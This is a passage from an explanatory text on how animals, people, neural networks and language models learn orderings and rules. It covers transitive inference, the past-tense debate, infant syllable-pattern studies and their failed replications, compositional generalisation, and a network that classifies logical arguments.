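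Jensen and colleagues conclude that no account based on associations between single pictures and rewards easily fits these results. This is a good argument against models that raise F's value with every reward, but not against the rule that corrects differences. Under that rule, once D and E differ by 1, more DE trials produce no error and D's rank stays the same, as the pigeons' choices suggest. If FG comes first, F settles at 0.5 and G at −0.5, while every new picture still has rank 0. The learner will therefore prefer F to a new picture and a new picture to G. The students did both, choosing G only about 20 per cent of the time when it was first paired with a new picture. At a learning rate of 0.2, losing twice in a row to new pictures would lower F to −0.04. Explaining why the monkeys avoided F requires a further assumption, such as a low starting rank for pictures shown at the beginning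 of a session.

*Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that an associative model alone could not explain some hens' choices, and suggests that those hens had a mental representation of the series.

### Separate and joint coding

The difference rule has one adjustable number per item, which makes ranking easy. A neural network has no such numbers at the start, and it could memorise the right response to each pair. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) analysed when a network trained in a standard way will generalise anyway.

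They considered very wide networks in which training changes only the final layer of weights. What such a network learns from one trial carries over to another according to how similar its activity is on the two. If the network treats all items alike, there are only three degrees of similarity. Two trials may be identical, share one item in the same position, or share nothing. Write *s*, *o* and *d* for these similarities. The result depends on a "conjunctivity factor",

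α = 1 − 2(*o* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*)

When α is 0, the network codes the two items separately, so two trials that share an item are halfway between identical and unrelated. When α is 1, it codes each pair as a unit, so AB is no more similar to AC than to DE. A common type of one-layer network has an α of about 0.15.

With separate coding, the output can only be one number for the first item minus another for the second, so the network has to learn ranks. With fully joint coding, it is a lookup table and can't generalise. Between the two, it partly learns ranks and partly memorises pairs. The memorised part helps with the trained pairs, so the ranks are closer together than they otherwise would be, but they stay in the right order for any α below 1. This may be why students in the 2017 experiment did slightly better on neighbouring pairs, which they had practised, than on pairs two steps apart.

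Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, made the task harder by adding an exception. Their task has nine items, A to I, with the usual neighbouring pairs and an extra pair in which F beats D. Since D beats E and E beats F, these three items form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of ranks can fit all three results. They want the learner to memorise this loop and still infer that C, which is above it, beats G, which is below it. They found that this kind of inference usually holds for the odds of one poker hand against another, which also contain loops.

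A network that codes items separately spreads its error evenly over the loop by giving D, E and F the same rank. A network with joint coding can memorise the loop, but its ranks change as well. Standard training keeps the weights small, and if pair-specific memory takes care of everything inside the loop, nothing ties the ranks above it to those below. Each group then centres on zero:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
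|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coding | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Loop left to pair memory | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Both rows give differences of 1 for the ordinary neighbouring pairs outside the loop. In the first row, C correctly beats G by 2, but the three items in the loop are tied. In the second, G beats C by 1, so the network makes a systematic error on a pair it has never seen. Actual networks fall between these rows, and with a moderate α they can both memorise the exception and generalise correctly. Adding items at both ends makes the error worse. With five ranks in each group instead of four, the item just above the loop has rank −1 and the one just below it has rank 1.

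A stronger penalty on large weights, which engineers often use to improve generalisation, also worsens the network's performance. It weakens the pair-specific memory, so the rising ranks inside the loop begin to determine the network's answers there. The network still correctly chooses F over D, because F has the higher rank, but it gets DE and EF wrong.

Cheng and Lippl looked for these errors in four small language models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on invented rankings of sports teams and poker hands. When the rankings contained no exception, the models generalised well. When they contained one, the models stayed above chance on new pairs within the top or bottom group, but results for pairs across the loop were erratic, and some models fell below 50 per cent. When training changed only the final layer and the penalty was strong, accuracy on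 C against G dropped below chance, and accuracy fell sooner on DE and EF than on FD. Adding items at the ends reduced accuracy more than lengthening the loop. The theory describes networks whose inner layers never change, but it also predicted errors surprisingly well under full fine-tuning, which changes those layers.

### Opposite effects of distance

People may not always use ranks. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters. But suppose they hear about four strangers: Max is shorter than Leo, Zoe is shorter than Owen, and Owen is shorter than Max. They may have to work out step by step that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call using ranks geometric and step-by-step deduction algebraic, and argue that distance affects the two strategies in opposite ways.

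For stored ranks, they assume that the learner compares two ranks that differ by the distance *d*, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The probability of a correct answer is then

Φ(*d* / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For step-by-step reasoning, they assume nine items in a row, of which the two at the ends never appear in a question. If a single premise links the two items in the question, the reasoner reads off the answer. Otherwise he starts at one of them and moves along the premises in a random direction. If he reaches the other item, he knows the answer. If he reaches the end of the row first, he knows the other item must lie the other way. His patience runs out after a random number of steps between one and five, and then he guesses.

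The table gives the results of these formulas, with σ = 3 as in their illustration.

| Distance | Accuracy with ranks | Accuracy with steps | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 85% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 84% | 82.5% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 91% | 80% | 3 |
| 5 | 95% | 77.5% | 3.25 |
| 6 | 98% | 75% | 3.5 |

Steps increase slowly because a reasoner who sets off in the wrong direction reaches the end sooner when the two items are far apart.

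Both patterns depend on the assumptions about noise. If σ were 0.3, a learner with stored ranks would be almost perfect at every distance. A reasoner with unlimited patience would be right at every distance too, but would still take longer on distant pairs. A reasoner could also read all the premises, work out a rank for each new item, and then compare ranks, which would produce the ordinary distance effect on unfamiliar material. Russin and colleagues expect this to be rare because it means reading the whole list to answer one question. It would make more sense for someone who expected many questions about the same list.

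### People and networks on old and new orders

In their first human experiment, Russin and colleagues told volunteers that aliens preferred some objects to others. Each volunteer learnt one order of seven pictures over 100 trials, answering questions only about pictures next to each other in that order. On most trials, a row of clues showed which object the aliens preferred in each of several pairs. The volunteers then took two tests, one on the same seven pictures with the clues hidden and one on new pictures with all the necessary clues shown. Of 65 recruits, 40 finished and met the criteria.

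Each extra step of distance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.33 for the familiar pictures and about 0.68 for the new ones. Response times for new pictures rose from about 5 seconds for neighbouring pairs to 15 for the most distant pair. For familiar pictures, they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and did not depend significantly on distance.

Only 22 of the 40 people showed both of the average accuracy patterns, improving with distance on the old order and getting worse with distance on the new one. Response times were more consistent, with 39 of the 40 slowing down as distance on the new order increased. During training, the researchers had inserted extra pictures between the neighbours, so a person relying on the clues sometimes had to combine several. In the first 50 trials, accuracy fell as the number of inserted pictures rose. In the last 50 it hardly did, as one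 would expect if people had switched from combining clues to relying on ranks.

Russin and colleagues also trained ten small transformers from scratch, first to solve ordering problems by writing out a chain of premises, and then on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order. The networks did better on distant pairs from the fixed order and worse on distant pairs from new orders, where they also needed more written steps. This shows that one network can have both strategies, but not that it would develop them unprompted, since the researchers had taught the networks to work in steps.

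The effect of distance also depended on the format of the steps. In a further experiment, distant pairs needed more steps in three of the four formats. In the fourth, the network recorded the relation it had inferred so far (A over C, then A over D) instead of copying premises, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps. A network can therefore use written steps without showing the predicted pattern.

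Language models provide a better test of whether both patterns arise without special training. The researchers tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions about familiar orders, such as which of two countries has more people, without any premises. For new orders, they received ten premises, in scrambled order, about the heights of people with common names. Four models lacked the knowledge to beat chance on the familiar orders. In 15 of the other 18, accuracy rose with distance on familiar orders and fell with distance on new ones, as predicted.

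The models gave these answers without writing out any reasoning, so the falling accuracy doesn't show that they were successfully following a chain. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model can fit only a limited number of consecutive steps into its fixed number of layers before it has to answer. When the models could write first, accuracy improved. Eighteen of the 19 models needed more writing for new orders than for familiar ones, and the amount needed for new orders grew with distance. These results don't settle whether the written steps cause the answers. Two earlier studies reported the ordinary distance effect in language models that received their premises in the prompt, so the reversal may depend on the model and the wording.

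### When the premises contradict what people know

A person who reads "the dog is heavier than the horse" and "the horse is heavier than the cow" should infer from these statements that the dog is heavier than the cow. Answering from stored knowledge leads to the opposite conclusion. Russin and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with statements about the weights of nine animals. The statements followed the real order for 49 people and a shuffled order for 50. The researchers told everyone to answer from the statements.

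People given true statements were more accurate at larger distances and typically took 1.9 seconds, while those given shuffled statements were less accurate at larger distances and typically took 10.3 seconds. Half the shuffled group's questions happened to have the same answer in reality. For animals two or more steps apart, people got 83 to 87 per cent of these questions right, but only 56 to 61 per cent of those where the statements contradicted reality. Many more people in the shuffled group had given up or answered at chance. The main effects remained when the researchers added back to the analysis everyone who had finished but answered at chance.

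Most people in the first group probably didn't read much of the statements. They were more likely than the others to say they had answered from general knowledge, and their task didn't penalise this. However, a few slow people in that group took longer over distant pairs, so some were apparently working through the statements even though they didn't need to.

The networks had the same trouble. When the small transformers had learnt one order very well and then received premises that reversed it, their immediate answers mostly followed the old order. When they wrote out enough steps, they switched to the new order, and they needed more steps for pairs that were further apart. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, language models were more accurate when the premises agreed with the facts than when the premises reversed them. Longer reasoning improved their answers to reversed premises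 in 98 of the 110.

### Interfering with one strategy at a time

The evidence for two strategies so far comes from answers and response times, but Russin and colleagues could also intervene on the networks' internal activity. In each network, they found a direction along which familiar items lay in order of rank, and they erased each item's position along it at every layer. Accuracy on the familiar order fell sharply, but accuracy after written reasoning was largely unaffected. When they reversed the direction, the networks chose the wrong item, more often for pairs further apart in rank. When they imposed an unrelated order along the direction, immediate answers shifted towards that order. These results show that the networks used the stored ranks.

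The researchers then ablated the two attention heads that drew most on the relevant premises while the network was writing its steps. Accuracy after reasoning now fell sharply, but answers about the familiar order did not change. In the language model Qwen3-32B, they got the same two results by erasing its rank direction and by ablating 32 of its 4,096 heads.

The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker for the heads than for the ranks. In the transformers from the first set of experiments, removing two random heads harmed reasoning about new orders almost as much as removing the two selected ones, so many heads probably contributed to that reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the selected heads with only one random set. Removing 16 heads instead of 32 impaired the model's reasoning on only one of three topics.

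Even when the two strategies use separate mechanisms, practising one may interfere with the other. In a 2006 study by Michael Frank and colleagues, one group took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an order. They later did better on new pairs than a group that had not taken it, though each group had only 11 people. Russin and colleagues imitated the drug by disabling the two premise-reading heads while a network learnt a fixed order. The network then did better on untrained pairs from that order and worse on new orders. The researchers had chosen the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks, but most of the other seven showed the same result.

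The strategy a network learns depends on its training data. The researchers trained networks on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. If a few orders dominated, the networks memorised their ranks and did poorly on new orders. If all were equally common, the networks learnt to reason from the premises but remembered the individual orders badly. Over a fairly wide range in between, they both remembered and reasoned well.

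The small transformers' step-by-step strategy comes close to symbolic rule-following, because the same procedure copies premises about any items and links premises that share an item. People working through new clues seem to do something similar. Russin and colleagues know of no other animal that has shown worse accuracy at larger distances. But animals in these experiments usually learn their premises over hundreds of trials, and people also seem to answer from ranks after far fewer trials. So an animal that could follow a chain of premises would have little reason to do so in the usual task.

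## Verb endings, syllable patterns and rules for new items

A stored rank helps only with items the learner has already met. A rule should also work for new ones, so researchers often take correct answers on new items as evidence of a rule. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko told children about a man who knew how to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday. Many answered "ricked", which they can't have heard before.

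Children often say "goed" and "comed" after correctly saying "went" and "came". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise a few words, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that a network could go through these stages without representing the rule anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape results from balls of wax pressing against one another.

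### A network for the past tense

The network receives the sounds of a verb's stem and produces the sounds of its past tense. It has 460 input units, 460 output units, and a weight from every input to every output. To code a word, Rumelhart and McClelland divided it into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came", for example, consists of start-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*m* and *a*-*m*-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, not counting those that include the start or end of a word. A network with a separate unit for each would need nearly two billion connections, and what it learnt about one triple would not carry over to similar ones.

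They therefore used units that respond to broader features. One unit becomes active for any vowel with a stop or nasal consonant on either side, so it responds to the middle of "came" and of many other words. Each triple activates 16 such units, plus most of the units with similar features, so what the network learns about one verb carries over to more verbs.

Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs, and the higher the total, the more likely the unit is to turn on. If it stays off when it should be on, the program raises those weights by 1 and lowers the unit's threshold by 1. If it turns on when it should be off, the program does the reverse.

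Rumelhart and McClelland used a much smaller network to show how this produces errors like "goed". Each "verb" is a set of three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular "past tense" keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible verbs is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

They first trained the network on the exception and one regular verb. After 20 presentations of each, it set each output unit correctly nearly 90 per cent of the time. Then they added the other 16 verbs. Nine of the 18 verbs contain input 7, and for eight of these the correct response is to turn output 7 off. After ten rounds, the network was replacing 7 with 8 in the exception too. After 40 rounds, it still got this part of the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it nearly always got it right.

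A few weights can handle both the rule and the exception. Suppose output 7 turns on whenever its total is above zero, and its weights are +2 from inputs 1 and 4, −3 from input 7, +1 from input 8, and 0 from the rest. The exception 1-4-7 gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which turns the output on. The regular verb 1-5-7 gives 2 − 3 = −1, which leaves it off, and the regular verb 2-5-8 gives 1, which turns it on. These weights also contribute to the network's responses to regular verbs, so the network has no separate entry for the exception.

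Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. From about the 11th round to the 30th, the network's output for the common irregular verbs matched forms with an added -ed better than it matched the correct forms. After that, the output gradually came to match the correct forms better.

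During this training, Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network's output with a few candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They estimated that having it produce words freely would have taken more than three years of computer time. By this comparison, the network also reproduced some finer details of children's errors. For example, mistakes like "wented" became more common relative to mistakes like "goed" as training went on.

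The model also responded freely to 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct form was among its clear responses, and it never clearly favoured the wrong variant of the ending, such as the *t* of "walked" where the *d* of "jogged" was correct. It regularised most of the irregular verbs ("catched", "digged") but also produced "wept" and "clung", evidently because they resemble verbs it had been trained on.

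### Pinker and Prince's objections

Some of the network's other responses were stranger, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail", "squawked" for "squat" and "toureder" for "tour". For six regular verbs, including "jump" and "warm", it gave no clear response. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that Berko's youngest children also gave the regular form of new verbs only about half the time. But a child who fails to add an ending makes a different kind of mistake from a network that turns "mail" into "membled".

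In their 1988 critique *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince argued that failures like these follow from the network's design. It codes a word as an unordered set of triples and ignores how often each occurs. If letters stand for sounds, "banana" and "bananana" contain the same triples, so the network can't tell them apart. It could learn to reverse every word about as easily as to leave the stem alone, because each triple would only have to activate its mirror image, yet no human language forms a tense this way. The network also can't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, since it receives only their sound.

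Pinker and Prince also rejected the network as an explanation of the stages in children's speech. Its errors began in the 11th round, exactly when regular verbs rose from 20 to 80 per cent of its vocabulary. The share of regular verbs in children's vocabularies does not jump like this when their errors begin. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change, but they thought it reasonable because children's vocabularies grow very quickly at some point.

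Pinker later developed an alternative, the words-and-rules theory. In this theory, people store irregular forms such as "went" in memory as whole words, and when they can't retrieve a past tense, they add -ed by rule. A child who knows "went" but fails to retrieve it in time says "goed". Memory also links words that sound alike, which is why some people turn the invented verb "spling" into "splung". Pinker therefore accepts something like Rumelhart and McClelland's network for irregular verbs but denies that it can replace the rule.

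McClelland and Patterson write in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that the rule-based and connectionist accounts make opposite predictions. If there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply equally to all verbs, whatever their sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair it without affecting memory for irregular forms. On the connectionist account, learning should be gradual, sound and meaning should affect how verbs are inflected, and no part of the system should handle only regular verbs.

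### What later networks repaired

Brain damage can affect regular and irregular past tenses differently, which at first seemed to favour two mechanisms but doesn't require a part of the brain devoted to the rule. Some patients who have trouble with grammar do worse with regular past tenses than with irregular ones, while others who have trouble finding words show the opposite pattern. In 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg reproduced much of this pattern with a single network that had units for both sound and meaning. Damaging the sound units mainly harmed its responses to new verbs, and damaging the meaning units mainly harmed its responses to irregular ones.

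Adding units for meaning lets a network distinguish "ring" from "wring". Other modellers placed a layer of units between input and output, trained the network by backpropagation, and studied how errors depend on the number and frequency of each type of verb. They found that the networks could regularise some verbs that they had previously inflected correctly, even without a sudden change in vocabulary.

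The odd outputs took longer to fix. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a network that reads and writes a word one sound at a time, so it needs no unordered triples. It learnt nearly all the verbs in its training set and added the right ending to almost all new regular ones. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues retrained this kind of network from different random starting weights and found that its agreement with people's judgments of invented verbs varied a good deal. Even when they combined many networks, the result matched those judgments less well than an older rule-based model did.

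Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes published that older model in 2003. It contains many rules of different reliability instead of a single "add -ed" rule. They found that people prefer the regular form of an invented verb more strongly if it ends like many real regular verbs. This counts against a rule that applies equally to all verbs, but not against rules in general.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) call the past tense quasiregular because exceptions depart from the main pattern to different degrees. "Kept" has the same final *t* as "walked", whereas "went" has nothing in common with "go". A network can use this overlap, while a model that strictly separates words from rules treats "kept" and "went" alike. But both kinds of model can now account for most of the basic facts, partly because the training vocabulary contains all the sounds in a new verb like "rick", as well as many similar verbs. Testing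 items that share less with the training material should distinguish the two accounts better.

### Infants and unfamiliar syllables

Marcus (1999) and three colleagues designed such a test for infants about seven months old. In the first of three experiments, 16 infants each listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. Half the infants heard triples of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and half heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". There were 16 different triples, each repeated three times. The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test triple played repeatedly from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light until the infant looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed.

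The infants looked longer when the pattern was new, which suggests that they had noticed the old one. A second experiment used syllables chosen so that infants couldn't tell the patterns apart by familiar sequences of phonetic features, such as a voiced consonant followed by an unvoiced one. A third compared ABB with AAB, because infants in the first two experiments could have noticed just that only one pattern contained an immediate repetition.

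| Experiment | Familiar pattern | New pattern | Infants who looked longer at the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ABA or ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2: the same, with controlled sounds | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3: AAB or ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They conceded that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could have passed the third experiment by noticing repetition. They thought this unlikely, given other evidence that infants attend to more.

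The finding entered the textbooks, but it has not replicated well. A meta-analysis of 91 later experiments found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original three. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked equally long at both patterns.

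*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) then combined data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months, whom 30 laboratories had tested with new recordings. Again there was no difference, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against an effect. Neither the infants' ages nor the number of languages they heard at home affected the result, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning.

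These results don't prove that infants miss the pattern. In some earlier experiments infants looked longer at the familiar pattern instead, so opposite preferences could cancel out in the average. But even then, the looking times would not be evidence that infants notice the pattern. Marcus and colleagues (2007) reported that infants learnt such patterns from speech but not from tones or animal sounds, but this result also needs caution because it relied on the same kind of measure.

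However, the difficulty for networks doesn't depend on infants, because an adult who hears that "ga ti ga" and "li na li" are correct can easily complete "wo fe" with "wo".

### Why a simple network can't copy a new syllable

Consider a network with one input unit and one output unit each for *ga*, *li* and *wo*. It receives the first syllable of an ABA triple and has to predict the third. All weights start at 0, and after each trial the delta rule changes every weight by

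0.5 × input × (target − output)

where the input is 1 for the syllable that is present and 0 for the others. After long training, the weights are almost exactly as follows:

| Input | Output *ga* | Output *li* | Output *wo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ga* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *li* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *wo* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network now receives *wo*, every output stays at 0. The *wo* input was 0 on every training trial, so the formula never changed the weights from it. A weight of 1 from *wo* to *wo* would continue the pattern, but a weight of 1 from *wo* to *ga* would fit the training data equally well. An observer can see that the first two rows follow the same rule, but the network has no mechanism for applying what it learns in one row to another.

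More layers don't help by themselves, because the weights that lead out of the *wo* input still never change. If the output units start out partly active, training makes matters worse by pushing the *wo* output towards 0 on every trial, since *wo* is never the correct answer. Marcus and his colleagues found the same failure in simulations of a simple recurrent network, which also receives its own previous internal activity as input.

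They allowed that a neural network might learn the pattern, but thought it would need some way to represent variables. They cited a network that John Hummel and Keith Holyoak had published in 1997, in which the unit for an item and the unit for its role fire at the same moment, so any item can fill any role.

### Coding, earlier training or a variable

One connectionist reply is to code syllables by their features, as Rumelhart and McClelland did with verbs. Suppose *ga* activates one feature unit, *li* activates a second, and *wo* activates both. Training on *ga* and *li* gives each feature a weight of 1 to itself, so the network copies *wo* correctly. It doesn't need a variable for syllables, because *wo* is a new combination of familiar features. But the network has to learn to copy each feature separately, so it won't correctly copy a test syllable that has a new feature.

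This is why the second infant experiment matters. All its training consonants were voiced, like *d* and *l*, while some test consonants were unvoiced, like *p* and *k*. A network might learn to predict a voiced consonant every time. It would then favour "ba po ba" over "ba po po", but also "ko ga ga" over "ko ga ko", so it would show no overall preference for ABA or ABB.

Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale (2001) instead coded each sound as a number on a continuous scale of sonority. A connection that has learnt to copy 2 and 4 also copies 3, and perhaps 7. This coding serves much the same purpose as a variable, since a single unit can take any value on the scale and one weight copies it. When Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley examined the network in more detail, they found that it reproduced the infants' results but had largely failed to learn the two patterns.

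Another reply is that seven-month-olds have already heard a great deal of speech before the experiment. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable in a long stream was the same as the one before. It then learnt to distinguish the patterns in the infant experiment. Marcus objected that the researchers' program had to compare the syllables to give the network the right answers, so the program contained the rule. That doesn't show that the trained network contains the rule, but it is unclear where an infant would get such feedback. The network would also still have trouble with a syllable whose units played no part in the earlier training.

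Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes let their network keep learning during the test. They froze the weights that had learnt the pattern and adjusted only the connections between the new syllables and the network's internal code. If a new triple has the old pattern, *wo* can take *ga*'s place, and the connections need less adjustment. This amounts to variable binding through slow weight changes, in which the frozen weights supply the roles and the adjustable weights assign items to them. Vilcu and Hadley found that this network did not match the infants' results either.

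Infants could also detect repetition without learning about particular syllables. Suppose the brain responds to each syllable with strength 1, but fatigue reduces this to 0.5 if it has just heard the same syllable and to 0.75 if one other syllable came in between. Whatever the syllables are, ABB then produces the strengths 1, 1, 0.5; ABA produces 1, 1, 0.75; and AAB produces 1, 0.5, 1. A learner that stores the average sequence of strengths can recognise the familiar pattern in new syllables. Marcus and his colleagues argued that detecting repetition requires a system to store one item and compare it with another. Fatigue does both, but in the same built-in way for every sound, and the learner never has to assign a syllable to a role.

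A mechanism of this kind might also explain an earlier result from the Netherlands, where, according to Geambașu and colleagues, infants preferred triples with an immediate repetition, whichever pattern they had heard in training. The mechanism wouldn't be enough for a person who has to complete "wo fe", because a weak response shows only that a syllable has occurred before. To produce the answer, a system has to retrieve *wo* itself, as some attention heads in language models can.

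### Commands with a new verb

Researchers later tested networks on whole instructions instead of single syllables. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known early test in 2018. It contains about 21,000 commands, such as "walk left twice", and the network must list the actions each one requires (in this case turn left, walk, turn left, walk). A network shows compositional generalisation if it can list the correct actions for new combinations of words from its training.

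When Lake and Baroni divided commands at random between training and testing, the recurrent networks of the time answered more than 99 per cent of the new commands correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on commands of every kind with the other verbs. When they tested commands such as "jump twice", the best network was right about 1 per cent of the time. If a network learns about each word separately, learning that "walk twice" means walking two times does not help it interpret "jump twice". With "turn left" in place of "jump", networks scored about 90 per cent, probably because commands such as "walk left" had already trained them to combine that action with others.

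Networks also failed when the test required longer sequences of actions than they had practised, getting at most about a fifth of the answers right. Within a few years, several specialised networks had solved the "jump" test. By 2022, large language models could handle nearly all the commands, including the long ones, when researchers prompted them to break a command into parts.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that an ordinary small transformer could learn to generalise if its training included practice in doing so. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems. Each problem had its own invented language and a few worked examples. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one, while "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. If the examples also show that "lug" means blue, then "lug blicket wif" must mean blue, green, blue. This is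 the ABA pattern again, but here the learner has to produce it.

Because the meanings changed from one problem to the next, memorising what "dax" meant did not help the network. It had to work out each word's role from the examples in its input. After training, its weights stayed fixed, but it could still interpret new languages. On one such language it got about 82 per cent of new instructions right, compared with 81 per cent for 25 people. It also made mistakes similar to theirs, such as putting the colours in the same order as the words when the language required another order.

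On the 2018 commands, the same method raised accuracy on "jump" to over 99 per cent, but the network got none of the longer sequences right. It also used a fixed list of words whose roles changed during training. A word with a new input unit would have untrained weights, as *wo* does in the three-syllable network, so Griffiths and colleagues describe the achievement as handling familiar inputs in new combinations. With such combinations, the network does something close to variable binding. It learned this through practice, helped by an architecture that can fetch items from earlier positions.

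### What success shows about people

Lake has also argued, with Griffiths and other co-authors, that such tests can no longer show a mind to be symbolic. Their argument relies on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves and what a correct solution would be, while an algorithmic-level account describes the representations and steps the system uses. Grammar may correctly describe what speakers achieve, even if no step in their heads applies a grammatical rule.

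Griffiths and colleagues make the same point about producing new structures as about combining familiar parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had regarded both abilities as signs that a system uses symbols. About 67 per cent of sentences from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure absent from its training text, and most of its new text was grammatical. People also depart from strict rules in ways that meta-trained networks imitate better than purely symbolic models do. Since people and networks both show these signs, the signs don't show which algorithm people use.

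This is a strong objection to the old inference, but the networks had far more to learn from than a child does. A large language model trains on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many as the 10 to 100 million a child probably hears. The relevant alternative to a symbolic mind is therefore a network without symbols that learns from what a child experiences. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on such input don't yet have strong symbolic abilities.

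The amount of language a learner has had affects how strongly passing a test of new combinations supports the view that the learner has built-in symbols. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner with such symbols has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If a network without them would have a 60 per cent chance after reading trillions of words, a pass after that much reading multiplies the odds in favour of symbols by only 1.5. If the network would have a 10 per cent chance after a childhood's worth of language, a child's pass multiplies the odds by 9. Success by a large language model therefore weakens the evidence from children less than it might seem to.

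Griffiths and colleagues could answer that evolution may have given children a head start, and that meta-learning can give a network one. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to train a network that could then learn simple formal languages from a few examples. But they generated its practice problems with a symbolic model, so the network's head start came from that model, even if its weights contain no symbols.

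A second objection to the argument is that training may have led the successful networks to implement symbols. People and networks would then pass the tests for the same reason, and the old inference would be right about both. Griffiths and colleagues leave this possibility open and say that support for symbols will have to come from new kinds of evidence or from a better understanding of how the networks work.

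## Networks and language models that judge arguments

In 1991 the philosopher William Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen described a neural network that judged short arguments such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The first premise of each argument joined two of four possible letters with "if ... then", "or" or "not both ... and", and either letter could have a "not" in front. The network had to indicate the type and validity of each of 576 arguments.

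Berkeley and four colleagues trained another network on the same arguments and published an analysis of it in 1995. It had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. Two input units coded the connective. The other twelve are enough to give three units to each of the four places for a letter, with two to pick out A, B, C or D and one for "not". The hidden units were most active at one particular total input and less active above or below it, whereas an ordinary unit becomes more active as its total input rises.

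After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran all 576 arguments through the network again, and recorded how active each hidden unit was for each argument. For each unit, they plotted one dot per argument, placed according to the unit's activity. For many units the dots formed separate bands with gaps between them, and the researchers looked for input features that all the arguments in a band shared. For example, every argument in a band might contain "or", or the same two inputs might have matching values in every argument.

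The simplest result came from hidden unit 8, whose activity depended on the connective:

| Average activity of unit 8 | Number of arguments | Connective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 192 | or |
| 0.11 | 192 | if ... then |
| 0.82 | 192 | not both ... and |

Most units were harder to label. Unit 3 stayed near zero for 456 arguments with no feature in common. It was most active for 86 arguments in which the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion and the second letter reappeared in the second premise. "If A then C; not C; therefore not A" has this arrangement, but so does "B or C; not C; therefore B".

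### The network's rule for modus ponens

Modus ponens is the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Every valid argument of this form put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. Berkeley and his colleagues could collect the features of those bands, write out the network's conditions for modus ponens, and compare them with those in a textbook.

| Condition | Textbook | Network |
|---|---|---|
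| The connective is "if ... then" | yes | yes |
| The "if" part and the second premise have the same letter | yes | yes |
| Both of these have a "not", or neither does | yes | yes |
| The "then" part and the conclusion have the same letter | yes | yes |
| Both of these have a "not", or neither does | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set, which never required it. By a rough count, the set's 576 arguments continue each first premise in four ways on average, out of 64 possible with four letters that may or may not have a "not". This count assumes that the first premise always joins two different letters. There are then 12 ordered pairs of letters, four ways to place "not", and three connectives, which makes 144 first premises.

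The following argument should expose the gap:

- If A then B.
- A.
- Therefore not B.

It meets all four of the network's conditions, so the network should classify it as valid modus ponens, although the conclusion is the opposite of what follows from the premises. This prediction follows from the reported rule, and Berkeley gives no result for such an argument. The network should also misclassify "If A then not B; A; therefore B", but not "If A then B; not A; therefore B", which breaks the third condition.

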